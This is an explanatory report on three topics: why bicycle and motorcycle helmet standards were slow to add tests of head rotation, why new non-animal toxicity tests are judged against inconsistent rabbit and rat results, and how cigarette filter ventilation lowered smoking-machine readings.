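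Later experiments on live primates supported Holbourn. Lloyd (2017) summarises work by Thomas Gennarelli and others, in which straight motion alone caused skull fractures and local bruising, while rotation caused concussion and bleeding over the surface of the brain. The animals' brains were much smaller than human ones, so researchers must scale these results, often with computer models, before they can set limits for people.

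Lloyd reports that COST 327, a European study of motorcycle crashes and helmets, attributed over 60% of fatal head injuries mainly to rotation and 31% mainly to linear forces. The investigators inferred how the riders' heads had moved from the injuries and the damage, because nobody had measured it.

### Ways to measure a blow

The simplest measure is peak linear acceleration, which doesn't depend on how long the blow lasts. But a longer blow can fracture the skull at a lower acceleration. In cadaver experiments that Lloyd cites, the threshold for fracturing the front or back of the skull was 250 g for a blow of 3 milliseconds and 140 g for one of 7 milliseconds.

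The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) includes duration:

HIC = maximum of (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration from t₁ to t₂)^2.5

Acceleration is in g and time in seconds, and a computer finds the interval that gives the highest value. If a helmet stops the head at a steady 100 g over 10 milliseconds, the HIC is 0.01 × 100^2.5, or 1,000. A harder helmet that stops it at 200 g in half the time gives an HIC of about 2,800, although the change in speed is the same.

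Engineers describe rotation by its peak velocity, in radians per second (one radian is about 57 degrees), or by its peak acceleration. The Brain Injury Criterion (BrIC) combines the peak velocities in three directions:

BrIC = √[(ωx ÷ 66.25)² + (ωy ÷ 56.45)² + (ωz ÷ 42.87)²]

Here ωx is for tilting the head towards a shoulder, ωy for nodding and ωz for turning left or right. Turning has the smallest divisor, so it counts as the most dangerous direction in the formula.

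| Measure | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Peak linear acceleration | The hardest moment of a straight blow | Duration, rotation |
| HIC | Strength and duration of a straight blow | Rotation |
| Peak rotational acceleration | How suddenly the head starts to turn | How long this lasts |
| Peak rotational velocity | How fast the head turns | How suddenly it reaches that speed |
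| BrIC | Rotational velocity, weighted by direction | Duration, linear acceleration |

None of these is final, and Demma, Tao and colleagues (2025) proposed a new version of BrIC with thresholds from a computer model of a primate's brain.

### What bicycle standards require in late 2026

Congress told CPSC in 1994 to base its bicycle helmet rule on existing voluntary standards, and the 300 g limit came from those standards. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Bicycle Helmets* (1998) records that Randy Swart, director of the Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute, suggested adding a test for rotational injury in a future revision. The agency replied that it was important to review new research periodically.

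The CPSC has never added a test of head rotation to its bicycle helmet standard. According to *Documents on the CPSC Bicycle Helmet Standard*, the only modification since 1998 was a letter to manufacturers about interpreting the wording on projections. In September 2026 the agency deleted an interim standard for helmets made between 1995 and 1999, as part of a campaign against outdated regulations, but CPSC (2026) said the permanent standard was unchanged. A month earlier, its staff were due to join an ASTM meeting about a possible standard for e-bike helmets. That work is at an early stage, as the meeting was only about an outline (CPSC, *ASTM F08.53 WK98012 Proposed Outline for E-Bike Helmet Standard*, 2026).

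The European standard, EN 1078, also limits only linear acceleration. The edition in force is *Helmets for pedal cyclists and for users of skateboards and roller skates* (2012), a harmonised standard from the standards body CEN, which confirmed it in February 2026.

CEN's draft replacement standard, *Helmets for cyclists*, will add an angled drop, in which the helmet hits a sloping anvil and the headform is free to turn. The formal vote on the draft is due to close on 5 January 2027, and publication is planned for 1 March.

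| | US rule | EN 1078 in force | EN 1078 draft (2023 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight drop, flat anvil | 6.2 m/s | 5.42 m/s | 5.42 m/s |
| Straight drop, curb-shaped anvil | 4.8 m/s | 4.57 m/s | 4.57 m/s |
| Limit on linear acceleration | 300 g | 250 g | 250 g |
| Angled drop | None | None | 6.5 m/s |
| Limit on rotational velocity | None | None | 35 rad/s |

A helmet that hits a 45° anvil at 6.5 metres per second is moving at 4.6 metres per second into the surface and 4.6 along it. The speed along the surface is slightly below the average cycling speed in TRL's *Effects of Headform Type on Cycle Helmet Safety Performance during Oblique Impacts*, which is 5.1 metres per second (18.4 km/h). The speed into the surface is lower than in the straight drop onto a flat anvil, so the angled drop can't replace that test.

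### From early rigs to UN Regulation 22.06

Motorcycle helmets had a kind of angled test much earlier. In one method in the previous version of the UN regulation, 22.05, the helmet hit a plate inclined at 15° and sensors in the plate measured the force along its surface. This was cheap because the headform needed no rotation sensors. But CEN's *Head protection* (2025), a technical report on the new European method, explains that the helmet mostly slides at this angle. The force on the plate also can't show how much energy the helmet absorbs.

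Other researchers dropped helmets onto a plate that moved sideways. They could set almost any combination of speed and angle, but the equipment was complex and expensive. For American football helmets, testers used a pneumatic ram that strikes a helmeted head on a flexible neck.

UN Regulation 22.06 has made rotation part of the approval test for motorcycle helmets since it came into force in 2021. The helmet hits a 45° anvil at 8 metres per second, and the limits are 10,400 radians per second squared for rotational acceleration and 0.78 for BrIC. The Snell Foundation, a private American organisation that certifies helmets, added glancing blows to its 2025 motorcycle standard. Disagreement among laboratories over which of several tools to use explains the long wait more accurately than a lack of tools, the reason given in an article in the newsletter of the US motorcycle industry's trade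 body (MIC, 2025).

CEN was slow to agree on a method. Its committee began discussing rotation in 2006, chose the angled drop in 2014 and published the method, EN 17950, in July 2024. The working group produced around 500 documents. Cost influenced the choice of the angled drop, since laboratories could adapt the drop towers they already owned. The group picked 45° partly because reconstructed cycling and riding accidents had average impact angles between 30° and 60°, and partly because angles of 30° to 45° are the hardest on a helmet.

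The headform took longer to develop. The existing European one had the wrong resistance to turning, which has little effect in a straight drop but a large effect in an angled one. Its makers had scaled every size from a single shape, and the larger sizes matched real heads poorly. Researchers at Delft University of Technology therefore based new shapes on scans of more than 4,000 heads.

### Friction and slippery liners

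The group also had to decide how slippery the headform should be. It had expected to use the head of the Hybrid III crash dummy, but its rubber skin grips helmet padding too firmly. In 2017 an expert from KU Leuven proposed measuring the friction between cadaver heads and helmet fabric, and the group settled on a coefficient of 0.3.

To check a headform, a technician wraps a polyester strap a quarter of the way round it, hangs a 2 kg weight from one end and pulls on the other:

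pull = weight × e^(μφ)

Here μ is the coefficient of friction and φ is the angle of contact, which is π/2 for a quarter turn. The weight exerts 19.6 newtons, so with a coefficient of 0.3, the strap starts to move at a pull of about 31 newtons.

The friction of the test headform's surface can change which helmets look best. The Swedish company Mips sells a thin layer that lets a helmet slide slightly around the head, so that less rotation reaches the brain. A sticky headform turns with an ordinary helmet, so adding the layer greatly reduces the rotation. On a more slippery headform, the ordinary helmet already slides, which leaves less for the layer to improve. Real scalps have hair and sweat, and they also move over the skull.

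Peter Halldin, who helped develop an early moving-plate rig, co-founded Mips, and experts from helmet manufacturers sat on CEN's working group. Their knowledge was useful, but they also had a commercial stake in which helmet properties would score well in the test.

Tests of these designs give mixed results. A 2022 comparison tested modern motorcycle helmets by dropping them onto a 45° anvil at 8 metres per second. Mips reduced every injury measure compared with conventional helmets, according to the study's conclusion as posted by racer123 (2025) in *Helmet safety* on a motocross forum. Lloyd (2025), in *Traumatic Head and Brain Injuries in Helmeted Motorcycle Crashes*, found that two advanced designs did only about 5% better on average than standard certified helmets.

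Buyers can't learn about such differences from a certification label because, as TRL points out, a standard doesn't report by how much a helmet passed. Ratings provide some of this information. SHARP, a British government scheme, gives motorcycle helmets up to five stars. Virginia Tech started rating bicycle helmets in 2018, using an angled anvil. Its researchers multiply how often a cyclist might experience each type of impact by the estimated risk of concussion, then add the results. If a helmet has a 5% risk in each of 20 mild impacts and a 60% risk in each of two severe ones, its score is 20 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.6, or 2.2. Lower scores are better. The university used a headform from American football, which CEN's group rejected partly because of its high friction, and a different headform might change the ranking.

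### The missing neck and the choice of impact sites

The new tests drop a dummy head without a neck or body. According to the Snell Foundation (2021), this assumes that the neck and torso have a negligible effect during the brief impact. CEN's group accepted that the neck affects how the head moves, but concluded that the effect is smaller in short impacts like those in its test. It also had no suitable dummy neck, because the Hybrid III's is stiffer than a human's.

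The assumption is more doubtful for some motorcycle crashes. If a rider's head hits a car while the body is still moving forward, the body keeps pushing on the head through the neck, which a test that drops a headform with no body attached doesn't reproduce.

The choice of impact sites is another problem. The 2022 comparison found that the point of impact strongly affected how well a helmet performed, and that this effect differed between injury measures. A test at a few fixed sites may therefore favour a helmet that performs worse than others at untested sites. Testing more sites would reduce this risk but use up more helmets.

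### Do certified helmets make rotational injuries worse?

The most serious finding against current helmets comes from Lloyd's 2025 study in the *Stapp Car Crash Journal*, which analysed 364 impacts with motorcycle helmets and 80 with a bare headform, at speeds from 6 to 18 metres per second. Certified helmets reduced HIC by 92% on average. At that rate, a helmet would reduce the HIC of a blow from 5,000 to 400, well below the 700 that Standard 208 allows in car crashes. But the estimated risk of moderate to critical rotational brain injury was 30% higher with a certified helmet than without one.

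Lloyd's explanation is that a helmet's size and weight add rotational inertia. He also says that the angled tests in Regulation 22.06, the new Snell standard and the international motorcycle racing standard fail to assess the risk correctly.

The result depends heavily on the test set-up. In Lloyd's 2017 experiments, wires guided a Hybrid III head and neck straight down onto flat concrete. A vertical drop has no sideways speed, so much of the rotation must come from an off-centre hit and the bending of the neck. In its report, CEN raises a similar objection to the ram tests in American football, where the flexible neck produces rotation that, in a fall, would come from force along the helmet's surface. The objection applies to any of the 2025 results that come from the same kind of drop.

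The proposed mechanism also works only in some crashes. A glancing blow turns a heavier object more slowly, although a wider helmet gives the blow more leverage. Extra inertia is harmful when the head is already swinging on the neck, because it makes the head harder for the neck to stop. Lloyd's rig may better represent a head that is already swinging, while a headform without a neck may better represent a glancing blow.

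Lloyd has interests of his own. His 2017 paper reported very promising results for a prototype helmet with a patent-pending liner, and his CV (Lloyd, 2026) lists an unsuccessful application for federal money to develop motorcycle helmets that protect the brain. He writes in *How much protection does your helmet really provide* that he has also served as an expert in motorcycle accident cases. Another laboratory should repeat his measurements, although these interests don't make them wrong.

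Field data clearly show that wearing a helmet is safer overall. Eric Teoh of IIHS told Ultimate Motorcycling, in *“Unhelmeted” Study Claims 22k Motorcycle Deaths*, that helmets are associated with a 37% lower risk of dying in a motorcycle crash. A 1996 study of about 3,400 injured cyclists in the Seattle area, which CPSC cited in its rule, found that the risk with a helmet was 65% lower for brain injury and 74% lower for severe brain injury. Helmet wearers may ride more carefully, but the researchers removed some of this bias by comparing cyclists who had head injuries to others who had come to the same emergency rooms.

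Lloyd could still be right despite these figures, because a large benefit can hide a smaller harm. Suppose 100 bareheaded riders suffer 20 skull fractures and 10 rotational brain injuries. If helmets prevented 18 of the fractures but caused three more rotational injuries, the total would still fall from 30 to 15. The cycling study makes a large hidden harm unlikely for bicycle helmets, since brain injuries as a whole became much rarer. Motorcycle helmets are heavier, so that result may not apply to them. A fair check would compare rotational brain injuries in helmeted and bareheaded riders who had similar crashes.

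A milder version of Lloyd's claim has independent support. In e-scooter crash tests by the German testing company DEKRA, a bicycle helmet cushioned the direct blow, but the forces from the head's rotation remained high. DEKRA ran only six crashes, all with one helmet model that had no Mips layer.

### Would an angled test become the next flawed convention?

EN 17950 leaves room for correction. It specifies how to drop the helmet and what to record, but the standard for each type of helmet sets the speed, impact sites and pass limits. Laboratories record linear and rotational motion in three directions throughout the impact, so they could later calculate a better injury measure from the same tests. In *Traumatic Brain Injury in Vulnerable Road Users*, Meng, Schindler and colleagues (2026) concluded from German crash data that new criteria may be needed for particular types of brain injury,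 so this flexibility may matter soon.

The draft of EN 1078 is more rigid. Its limit of 35 radians per second is the same in every direction, although BrIC weights them differently. At that speed, BrIC is 0.53 (35 ÷ 66.25) if the head only tilts sideways and 0.82 if it only turns left or right, and 0.82 would fail the UN limit for motorcycle helmets. The draft requires the angled test only at room temperature and on the smallest headform that fits, while the straight drops include hot, cold and artificially aged helmets. It also cites a specific edition of the test method, EN 17950, so later improvements to the method would not automatically apply to bicycle helmets.

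Some of these choices will probably look wrong in twenty years. Adopting the test still seems better than waiting, because helmets must also pass the existing straight-drop tests. The main danger is that manufacturers will design for the test's particular friction and impact sites. CEN could reduce this danger by comparing approved helmets with injury records and revising the limits.

The US bicycle helmet rule took effect in 1999, when its lack of a head rotation test was already a known flaw, so the replacement lag is 27 years so far. Lock-in can explain only about the last two of those years, because CEN published its test method in 2024. The earlier delay came mostly from the lack of an agreed headform and test. CPSC now has a method that runs on adapted drop towers, but it would still have to choose a limit and show that the benefit justifies the cost.

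## Why are new toxicity tests judged against the animal tests they would replace?

Companies that sell chemicals often have to find out whether their products can poison people, burn their skin or damage their eyes. For most of the twentieth century, laboratories tested this on animals. Newer methods use human cells, tissue from slaughterhouses or computer models, and their developers usually have to show that the results agree with those of past animal tests. Toxicologists rarely have human results to use for comparison, because they can't expose volunteers to chemicals that might seriously injure them.

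### The LD50 and the Draize test

In 1927 the British pharmacologist J. W. Trevan proposed the LD50, the dose that kills half of the animals tested. He wanted a reliable way to measure the strength of drugs such as digitalis, which varied from batch to batch. The LD50 is much more stable than the smallest fatal dose, which depends heavily on which animals a laboratory uses. If 2 of 10 rats die at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg), 5 of 10 at 200 and 9 of 10 at 400, the LD50 is about 200 mg/kg. Regulators later used the LD50 to choose warning labels for pesticides and industrial chemicals.

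John Draize and two colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the standard eye test in 1944. A technician puts 0.1 millilitres of a substance inside a rabbit's lower eyelid and leaves the other eye untreated for comparison. An observer examines the eye after 1, 24, 48 and 72 hours, and continues for up to three weeks if necessary. The observer scores the cornea from 0 to 4 for cloudiness, the iris from 0 to 2 for damage, and the conjunctiva (the lining of the eyelids) from 0 to 3 for redness and 0 to 4 for swelling.

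These scores are partly a matter of opinion. For example, a "deeper crimson red" earns 2 points for redness and a "beefy red" earns 3. *The Isolated Chicken Eye test to replace the Draize test in rabbits* (Prinsen, Hendriksen and colleagues, 2017) reports that officials recognised this problem when the FDA adopted the test in 1961. The agency issued an illustrated scoring guide three years later.

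Most hazard labels now follow the United Nations' Globally Harmonized System (GHS), which puts serious eye damage in Category 1 and irritation that clears up within 21 days in Category 2. In a test on three rabbits, a substance belongs in Category 2 if at least two have an average redness of 2 or more over the second, third and fourth examinations. Suppose two rabbits score 2, 2 and 2, and the third scores 1 each time. If the observer gave one of the first two rabbits a single 1 instead of a 2, its average would be 1.67 and the substance would need no label. *Cosmetics Europe compilation of historical serious eye damage/eye irritation in vivo data* describes many borderline studies in which the category depended on one score in one animal.

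### What happens when laboratories repeat the animal tests

In 1971 the toxicologists Carrol Weil and Robert Scala published a comparison in which 24 laboratories tested the same nine substances in rabbits' eyes. The standard deviation between laboratories was 42% to 59% of the average score, according to Karmaus, Kreutz and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies*. If a substance scores 40 points on average, a standard deviation of 50% means about a third of laboratories would score it below 20 or above 60. Weil and Scala advised federal agencies not to put the test into any new regulations. Ten years later the OECD adopted the test as an international guideline. The OECD's members, mostly rich countries, accept each other's safety data if laboratories follow its guidelines.

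The EU's chemicals law, REACH, later produced a much larger set of results, because companies had to submit their safety data. Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Draize Eye Irritation Testing and its Prediction*, found 9,782 Draize studies of only 3,420 substances in these files. For 491 substances with repeated tests, they could work out how often a second test gave the same result as the first:

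| First result | Chance of the same result in another test |
|---|---|
| Category 1 (serious damage) | 73% |
| Category 2A (irritation) | 33% |
| Category 2B (mild irritation, gone within 7 days) | 16% |
| No category | 94% |

When a substance rated 2A or 2B was tested again, the most likely result was no category. About three quarters of the substances with usable results were non-irritants, which makes the 94% less impressive. The files also have weaknesses, since some entries use results from similar substances and a computer program had to interpret the companies' descriptions. Another analysis, which merged the two subcategories, found 71% agreement for Category 2, so much of the disagreement is about how mild an irritant is.

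Adriaens, Barroso and colleagues (2013), in *Retrospective analysis of the Draize test for serious eye damage/eye irritation*, estimated how much a substance's classification depends on which rabbits are tested. They pooled the rabbits from 2,134 studies by category and repeatedly drew three at random. At least 11% of the trios from Category 1 were classified as Category 2, and about 12% of those from Category 2 were classified as no category. Fewer than 1% moved to a higher category. The trios mixed rabbits that had received different substances, so these figures only approximate how often repeating a test would change the result.

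LD50 results also vary considerably between studies of the same chemical. Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies*, collected results for 2,441 chemicals with more than one value on record. On average, repeated studies put a chemical in the same hazard category only 60% of the time. The margin of uncertainty was a factor of about 1.7 in either direction, so a measured LD50 of 250 mg/kg could mean anything from about 140 to 430 mg/kg, a range that crosses the GHS category boundary at 300 mg/kg.

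The 60% may be too low. When a chemical had two identical values, the researchers often couldn't tell whether they came from two studies or from one study listed in two databases. They kept only one, which probably removed some repeat tests that agreed perfectly.

### What a perfect method would score

In their 2026 review, Karmaus and colleagues note that regulators mostly adopted animal tests because of historical precedent, without formal validation. New methods face more scrutiny. To validate one, researchers typically choose substances with known animal results, send coded samples to several laboratories, and measure how well the laboratories' results match each other and the animal results.

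Regulators rely on past animal results to keep product labels consistent. The GHS defines its eye categories by effects in rabbits, and a new method whose results differed from the rabbit data would give similar products different labels. But the animal data contain errors, which limit how well any new method can score against them.

Suppose that every substance either irritates human eyes or doesn't, and that the rabbit test gives the right answer 90% of the time. Two rabbit tests of the same substance agree if both are right or both are wrong:

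0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or 82%

A perfect new method agrees with the record only where the rabbit test was right, which is 90% of the time. A regulator that demanded 95% agreement would reject it. If the new method is right with probability m, then:

agreement = 0.9 × m + 0.1 × (1 − m) = 0.1 + 0.8m

| How often the new method is right | How often it agrees with the rabbit record |
|---|---|
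| 100% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 80% | 74% |

Suppose the rabbit test's record is wrong about 10 of 100 substances. A new method can then score above 90% against that record only by repeating some of the rabbit test's mistakes. A method that scores 97% differs from the record on three substances, so it must be wrong about at least seven. The same problem arises wherever the reference answers contain errors, including in AI evaluations.

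The calculation assumes that there are only two possible results and that the rabbit test is equally accurate for every substance. It also assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, and that each test's errors are independent of every other's.

Real errors aren't symmetric. Adriaens and colleagues concluded from their simulation that the Draize test tends to put substances in too high a hazard category. Suppose 12 of every 100 substances recorded as irritants are harmless, and the record is otherwise correct. A perfect method would then seem to miss 12% of irritants, and a regulator might reject it as dangerous.

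The errors are also not fully independent. The first OECD guideline for the test, from 1981, included a warning that albino rabbits are more sensitive than people to most eye irritants. If every rabbit overreacts to a substance, repeated tests will consistently overstate how much it irritates people. Even if the rabbit test gave the same result every time, a method that predicted human reactions perfectly could match it only for substances that affect rabbits and people alike.

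Researchers can reduce the random errors by using substances that laboratories have already tested several times. If three independent tests are each right 90% of the time, the majority result is right 97.2% of the time, so a perfect method would agree with it often enough to pass a 95% target. Researchers can also leave out substances with inconsistent results, as Adriaens and colleagues recommend, but then the study provides little evidence about borderline cases.

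Another option is to set lower targets. For eye tests that combine several methods, the OECD requires at least 75% agreement with the Draize test for Category 1, 50% for Category 2 and 70% for substances without a category. *Development of a Defined Approach for Eye Hazard Identification of Solid Chemicals* reports that a new combination for solids scored 77.4%, 52.3% and 70.0%, which was enough for adoption. Lower targets allow for inconsistent rabbit results, but they also make it easier for a mediocre method to pass. A score of 52.3% doesn't show whether the rabbit test or the new method was wrong when the two disagreed.

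### The long route of the isolated chicken eye

In April 1980 the campaigner Henry Spira placed a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* asking how many rabbits the cosmetics company Revlon blinded "for beauty's sake". Within a year Revlon had given $750,000 for research into alternatives. According to Prinsen and colleagues, researchers expected to replace the Draize rabbit eye test within several years.

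One promising idea was to test substances on isolated eyes instead of live animals. In 1981 a researcher named Burton published a test using isolated rabbit eyes, and Koëter and Prinsen, of the Dutch research institute TNO, evaluated it on 34 substances in 1985. TNO later switched to the eyes of chickens from slaughterhouses. A technician mounts the eye in a chamber, keeps it moist with salt solution, applies the substance for ten seconds and rinses it off. Over the next four hours, the laboratory measures how much the cornea swells, how cloudy it becomes and how much dye the damaged surface absorbs. Swelling can be measured objectively, unlike the redness of a live rabbit's eye.

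In a thesis on the chicken eye test, Prinsen (2014) recalls that a TNO report for the European Community found many alternative tests in the early 1980s. Universities and companies had developed them for their own use, and hardly anyone had standardised or validated them. A later European study, published in 1991, compared seven methods on 21 chemicals. The isolated rabbit eye test gave consistent results in three laboratories and usually predicted the right grade of irritation.

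The European Commission and the British Home Office organised a much larger study, which appeared in 1995. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 60 chemicals with nine methods, including the isolated chicken eye test. None could replace the Draize test across the full range of chemicals, although some showed promise for surfactants, the cleaning agents in soaps and detergents.

Inconsistent rabbit scores were part of the problem, because random noise in the reference lowers correlations as well as percentages. If 36% of the variation in rabbit scores is noise, even a perfect method can reach a correlation of at most √0.64, or 0.8.

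But the new methods also had gaps that a perfect reference would not have closed. Adriaens and colleagues found that 36% to 65% of Category 1 substances, depending on the database, were classified that way only because the damage persisted. Redness of the conjunctiva contributed to 75% to 81% of Category 2 classifications. An isolated eye has no blood supply to make it red, and a four-hour test is too short to show whether an injury heals.

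The OECD accepted the isolated chicken eye test in 2009, but only for identifying substances that cause serious eye damage. In 2013 it also accepted the test for identifying substances that need no hazard label. The test still couldn't identify the irritants in between, so laboratories had to combine it with other methods or use rabbits.

In 2022 the OECD adopted its first complete non-animal procedures for classifying liquids. These "defined approaches" apply a fixed rule to the results of several methods, so nobody has to judge which result to believe. The OECD later added solids and, in June 2025, surfactants, as Slankster-Schmierer (2025) reports in *OECD Releases 2025 Test Guideline Programme Updates*. The OECD's *Test No. 467* now allows laboratories to use these procedures alone to place a substance in Category 1, Category 2 or neither.

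US regulators have moved in the same direction. EPA (2024) announced a new framework for judging the eye hazards of new industrial chemicals, and said that rabbit tests "do not provide consistent results", particularly for mild and moderate irritants. The agency now gives more weight to non-animal data. In June 2026 it added 13 methods to its list of accepted alternatives, including an eye test with human cells. This was the list's first update in five years, according to the Physicians Committee, which campaigns against animal testing. EPA (2026) also has a non-animal framework for skin irritation, which laboratories also traditionally tested on rabbits.

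The Draize test has still not been fully replaced, 55 years after Weil and Scala's study. In 2016, the EU made non-animal eye tests the normal first choice for industrial chemicals, with rabbit tests as a fallback. The US EPA has a standard non-animal approach for antimicrobial cleaning products but considers it only case by case for other pesticides.

Strictly defined, lock-in can explain only about the last four years of the delay, because no complete replacement was available before 2022. But the old test's inconsistent results contributed to the earlier delay by making it harder to show that any replacement worked.

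### How the classical LD50 lost its guideline

The LD50 had a shorter route. In 1981 the toxicologists Gerhard Zbinden and Marina Flury-Roversi published an influential critique, arguing that the test used many animals to produce a number whose precision was of little practical value. A regulator who only needs to know whether an LD50 lies between 50 and 300 mg/kg gains little from a precise estimate of 120. That year's OECD guideline called for at least three dose groups of ten animals. The OECD then accepted three methods that use fewer:

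| Method | Accepted | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dose procedure | 1992 | Small groups receive one of a few set doses, and the laboratory looks for clear signs of poisoning instead of deaths |
| Acute toxic class method | 1996 | Three animals at a time receive a set dose, and the number of deaths determines the next step |
| Up-and-down procedure | 1998 | One animal at a time receives a dose, which goes up for the next animal if it survives and down if it dies |

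The OECD deleted the classical guideline in December 2002. Lock-in can explain about ten years of the 21-year replacement lag, since the first alternative was ready in 1992. The deletion ended the option of staying with the familiar test, because new studies using it no longer qualified for automatic acceptance in other member countries.

The three methods were easier to judge against existing animal tests than the isolated chicken eye was. They still measured poisoning by mouth in live rodents, so their results fitted the existing hazard categories. They used fewer animals but kept the same basis for the record, so they did little to show whether a rat's response predicts a person's.

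In August 2026 EPA (2026) announced that it would accept a calculation in place of oral toxicity tests for some pesticide products. The GHS mixtures equation estimates a product's LD50 from those of its ingredients:

100 ÷ LD50 of the product = sum of (percentage of each ingredient ÷ its LD50)

Suppose a product is 10% an ingredient with an LD50 of 200 mg/kg, 20% an ingredient with an LD50 of 1,000 mg/kg, and 70% water. Dividing each ingredient's percentage by its LD50 and adding the results gives 10 ÷ 200 + 20 ÷ 1,000, or 0.07. The product's LD50 is then 100 ÷ 0.07, or about 1,430 mg/kg.

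EPA's *Strategic Vision for Adopting New Approach Methodologies* reports that the equation and the animal test agreed on which of four toxicity categories a product belonged in for only 55% of 671 products. Repeated rat tests of single chemicals agree only about 60% of the time, so the 55% figure is no reason to dismiss the equation. It also doesn't prove that the equation is as good as a rat test, because the two figures come from different sets of products and chemicals. Agreement rose to 82% when the categories for less toxic products were merged, and EPA will use the equation to identify products with very low oral toxicity.

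The EU plans to use computer models for the oral toxicity of industrial chemicals. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) lists this as a short-term change to the technical annexes of REACH. A model trained on thousands of rat studies can average out some of their random errors and may predict the typical rat result better than one new study would, but it can't remove errors that all the studies share. The mixtures equation has the same limitation if the ingredients' LD50s come from rats.

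### Judging a method by human biology

Some toxicologists want to stop judging new tests mainly by whether they agree with animal results. They would ask whether a method measures a process that causes the injury in people, whether laboratories can repeat its results, and whether it is accurate enough for the decision at hand. For an eye test, researchers could grow a layer of human corneal cells, apply the substance and measure how deep the damage goes. Deep damage is less likely to heal, so the result is relevant to human injury even if it doesn't match a rabbit's score.

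In an evaluation of eye tests for 29 agricultural pesticide products, EPA and other researchers compared several non-animal methods with each other and considered how closely each one represents the human eye, instead of just counting matches with old rabbit results. The FDA proposed a similar approach for drugs in a 2026 draft guidance. It lists human biological relevance among four principles for validating new methods, dvm360 reports. According to Xtalks' *FDA Sets Framework for Non-Animal Methods in Preclinical Testing*, developers won't need full validation before using a method, but must show that its data are reliable and relevant to the question.

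For medicines, researchers can sometimes check both kinds of test against human data, because clinical trials record which doses cause harm. Karmaus and colleagues describe one such comparison in their 2026 review. To stay below the harmful human dose for at least 95% of the drugs, researchers had to divide the doses from rodent studies by at least 100. For doses from tests with human cells and proteins, dividing by 10 was enough. This shows that the cell tests can be protective without matching the rodent results, but it doesn't prove that they were more accurate, because their doses were lower to begin with. Industrial chemicals rarely have such human data.

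The OECD is revising its main validation rules, the *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005). An EPA presentation (2024) listed "relevance beyond accuracy" among the priorities, along with more practical guidance and rules for combined methods. The project group is also drafting criteria for when a method is ready for an expensive validation study, with separate templates for laboratory and computer methods (EPA, 2025). The revision is due by the end of 2027.

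Under the European Commission's *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026), non-animal methods must provide protection equivalent to that of established methods. To check this, regulators have to know how much protection the animal tests provide, and the Commission lists determining that as long-term work. It also plans to develop a classification system that doesn't depend on animal tests. Without one, results from new methods still have to be translated into categories based on tests in rabbits and rats.

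Critics of the new approach worry that without a reference test, nobody will notice a method's errors. Cells in a dish, for example, may lack the enzymes that turn a harmless substance into a poison in the body. Comparing several methods helps only if they have different weaknesses. Three tests on isolated corneas could agree and all miss an injury that appears a week later. A convincing account of how an injury happens can also be incomplete.

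Past animal results can still help to catch such errors, even if they are too unreliable to be the standard a new test must meet. Repeated Draize tests agree fairly well on substances that cause serious damage, but much less well on mild irritants. If several rabbit studies found that a substance destroyed the cornea and a new method rates it harmless, researchers should find out why before anyone relies on the method. A disagreement over whether a substance is mildly irritating is much weaker evidence against the new method. Reports from poison centres and workplace accidents can provide a further check, although the dose is often unknown.

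## What happens when products are designed around fixed laboratory conditions?

A laboratory test needs fixed conditions so that different laboratories get the same result. But once these conditions are public, manufacturers can design products to improve their test results more than their performance in real use. This is called test tuning. Two of the best-measured examples are cigarettes with holes in their filters and cars designed for the European driving cycle. Researchers could compare the laboratory figures with what smokers absorbed and how much fuel drivers bought.

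### The smoking machine

A smoking machine draws smoke from a lit cigarette through a pad called a Cambridge filter, which traps the particles. The laboratory weighs the trapped material, subtracts the water and nicotine, and reports the rest as tar. The standard machine takes a 35-millilitre puff over two seconds, once a minute, until the cigarette burns down to a fixed length. Chemists at the American Tobacco Company described this puff in 1936.

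In 1966 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, told cigarette companies that they could generally publish tar and nicotine figures from this method. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Trade Commission Guidance Regarding Tar and Nicotine Yields in Cigarettes*, the companies had to keep adequate test records and could not suggest that a low figure made a cigarette less harmful. ISO later used the same puff in its international standards.

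At the time, most public health officials believed that less tar could mean less lung cancer, and the FTC wanted smokers to have uniform figures for comparing brands. According to a National Cancer Institute history of the method, the aim from the outset was to produce standardised data, not to replicate how people smoke.

Judged by the machine, cigarettes improved greatly. The average American cigarette yielded about 22 mg of tar in 1968 and 12 mg in 1998.

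### How ventilation holes lower the reading

Much of this improvement came from rings of tiny holes in the paper around the filter. During each puff, air enters through the holes and dilutes the smoke. The machine leaves the holes open, but smokers often cover some of them with their fingers or lips. Smokers also want a certain amount of nicotine, so they puff harder or more often on a weak cigarette, which researchers call compensation.

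The volume of undiluted smoke that leaves the tobacco each minute is roughly:

smoke = puff volume × (1 − ventilation) × puffs per minute

Ventilation here is the share of each puff that enters through the holes. Suppose it is 80% when they are open:

| | Puff | Ventilation | Puffs per minute | Smoke per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard machine | 35 ml | 80% | 1 | 7 ml |
| Same puffs, holes covered | 35 ml | 0% | 1 | 35 ml |
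| Bigger, more frequent puffs, holes open | 55 ml | 80% | 2 | 22 ml |
| Bigger, more frequent puffs, holes covered | 55 ml | 0% | 2 | 110 ml |

The last row uses the settings of a stricter "intense" method that Canada introduced in 2000. The difference per cigarette is smaller than the difference per minute because a cigarette burns down sooner when someone puffs on it more often.

### What smokers took in

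Martin Jarvis and colleagues compared the machine's figures with the nicotine intake of 2,031 smokers in a 1998 English health survey. They estimated intake from the level of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, in each person's saliva.

| Cigarettes | Nicotine according to the machine | Estimated intake per cigarette |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-yield tenth | 0.14 mg | 1.17 mg |
| Highest-yield tenth | 0.91 mg | 1.31 mg |

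In machine tests, the strongest cigarettes delivered 6.5 times as much nicotine as the weakest, but their smokers took in only about 12% more than smokers of the weakest. The survey measured nicotine, not tar, but a smoker who draws more smoke to get nicotine also inhales more tar. People who choose weak cigarettes may differ from other smokers, so the figures don't show exactly what would happen if one person switched brands.

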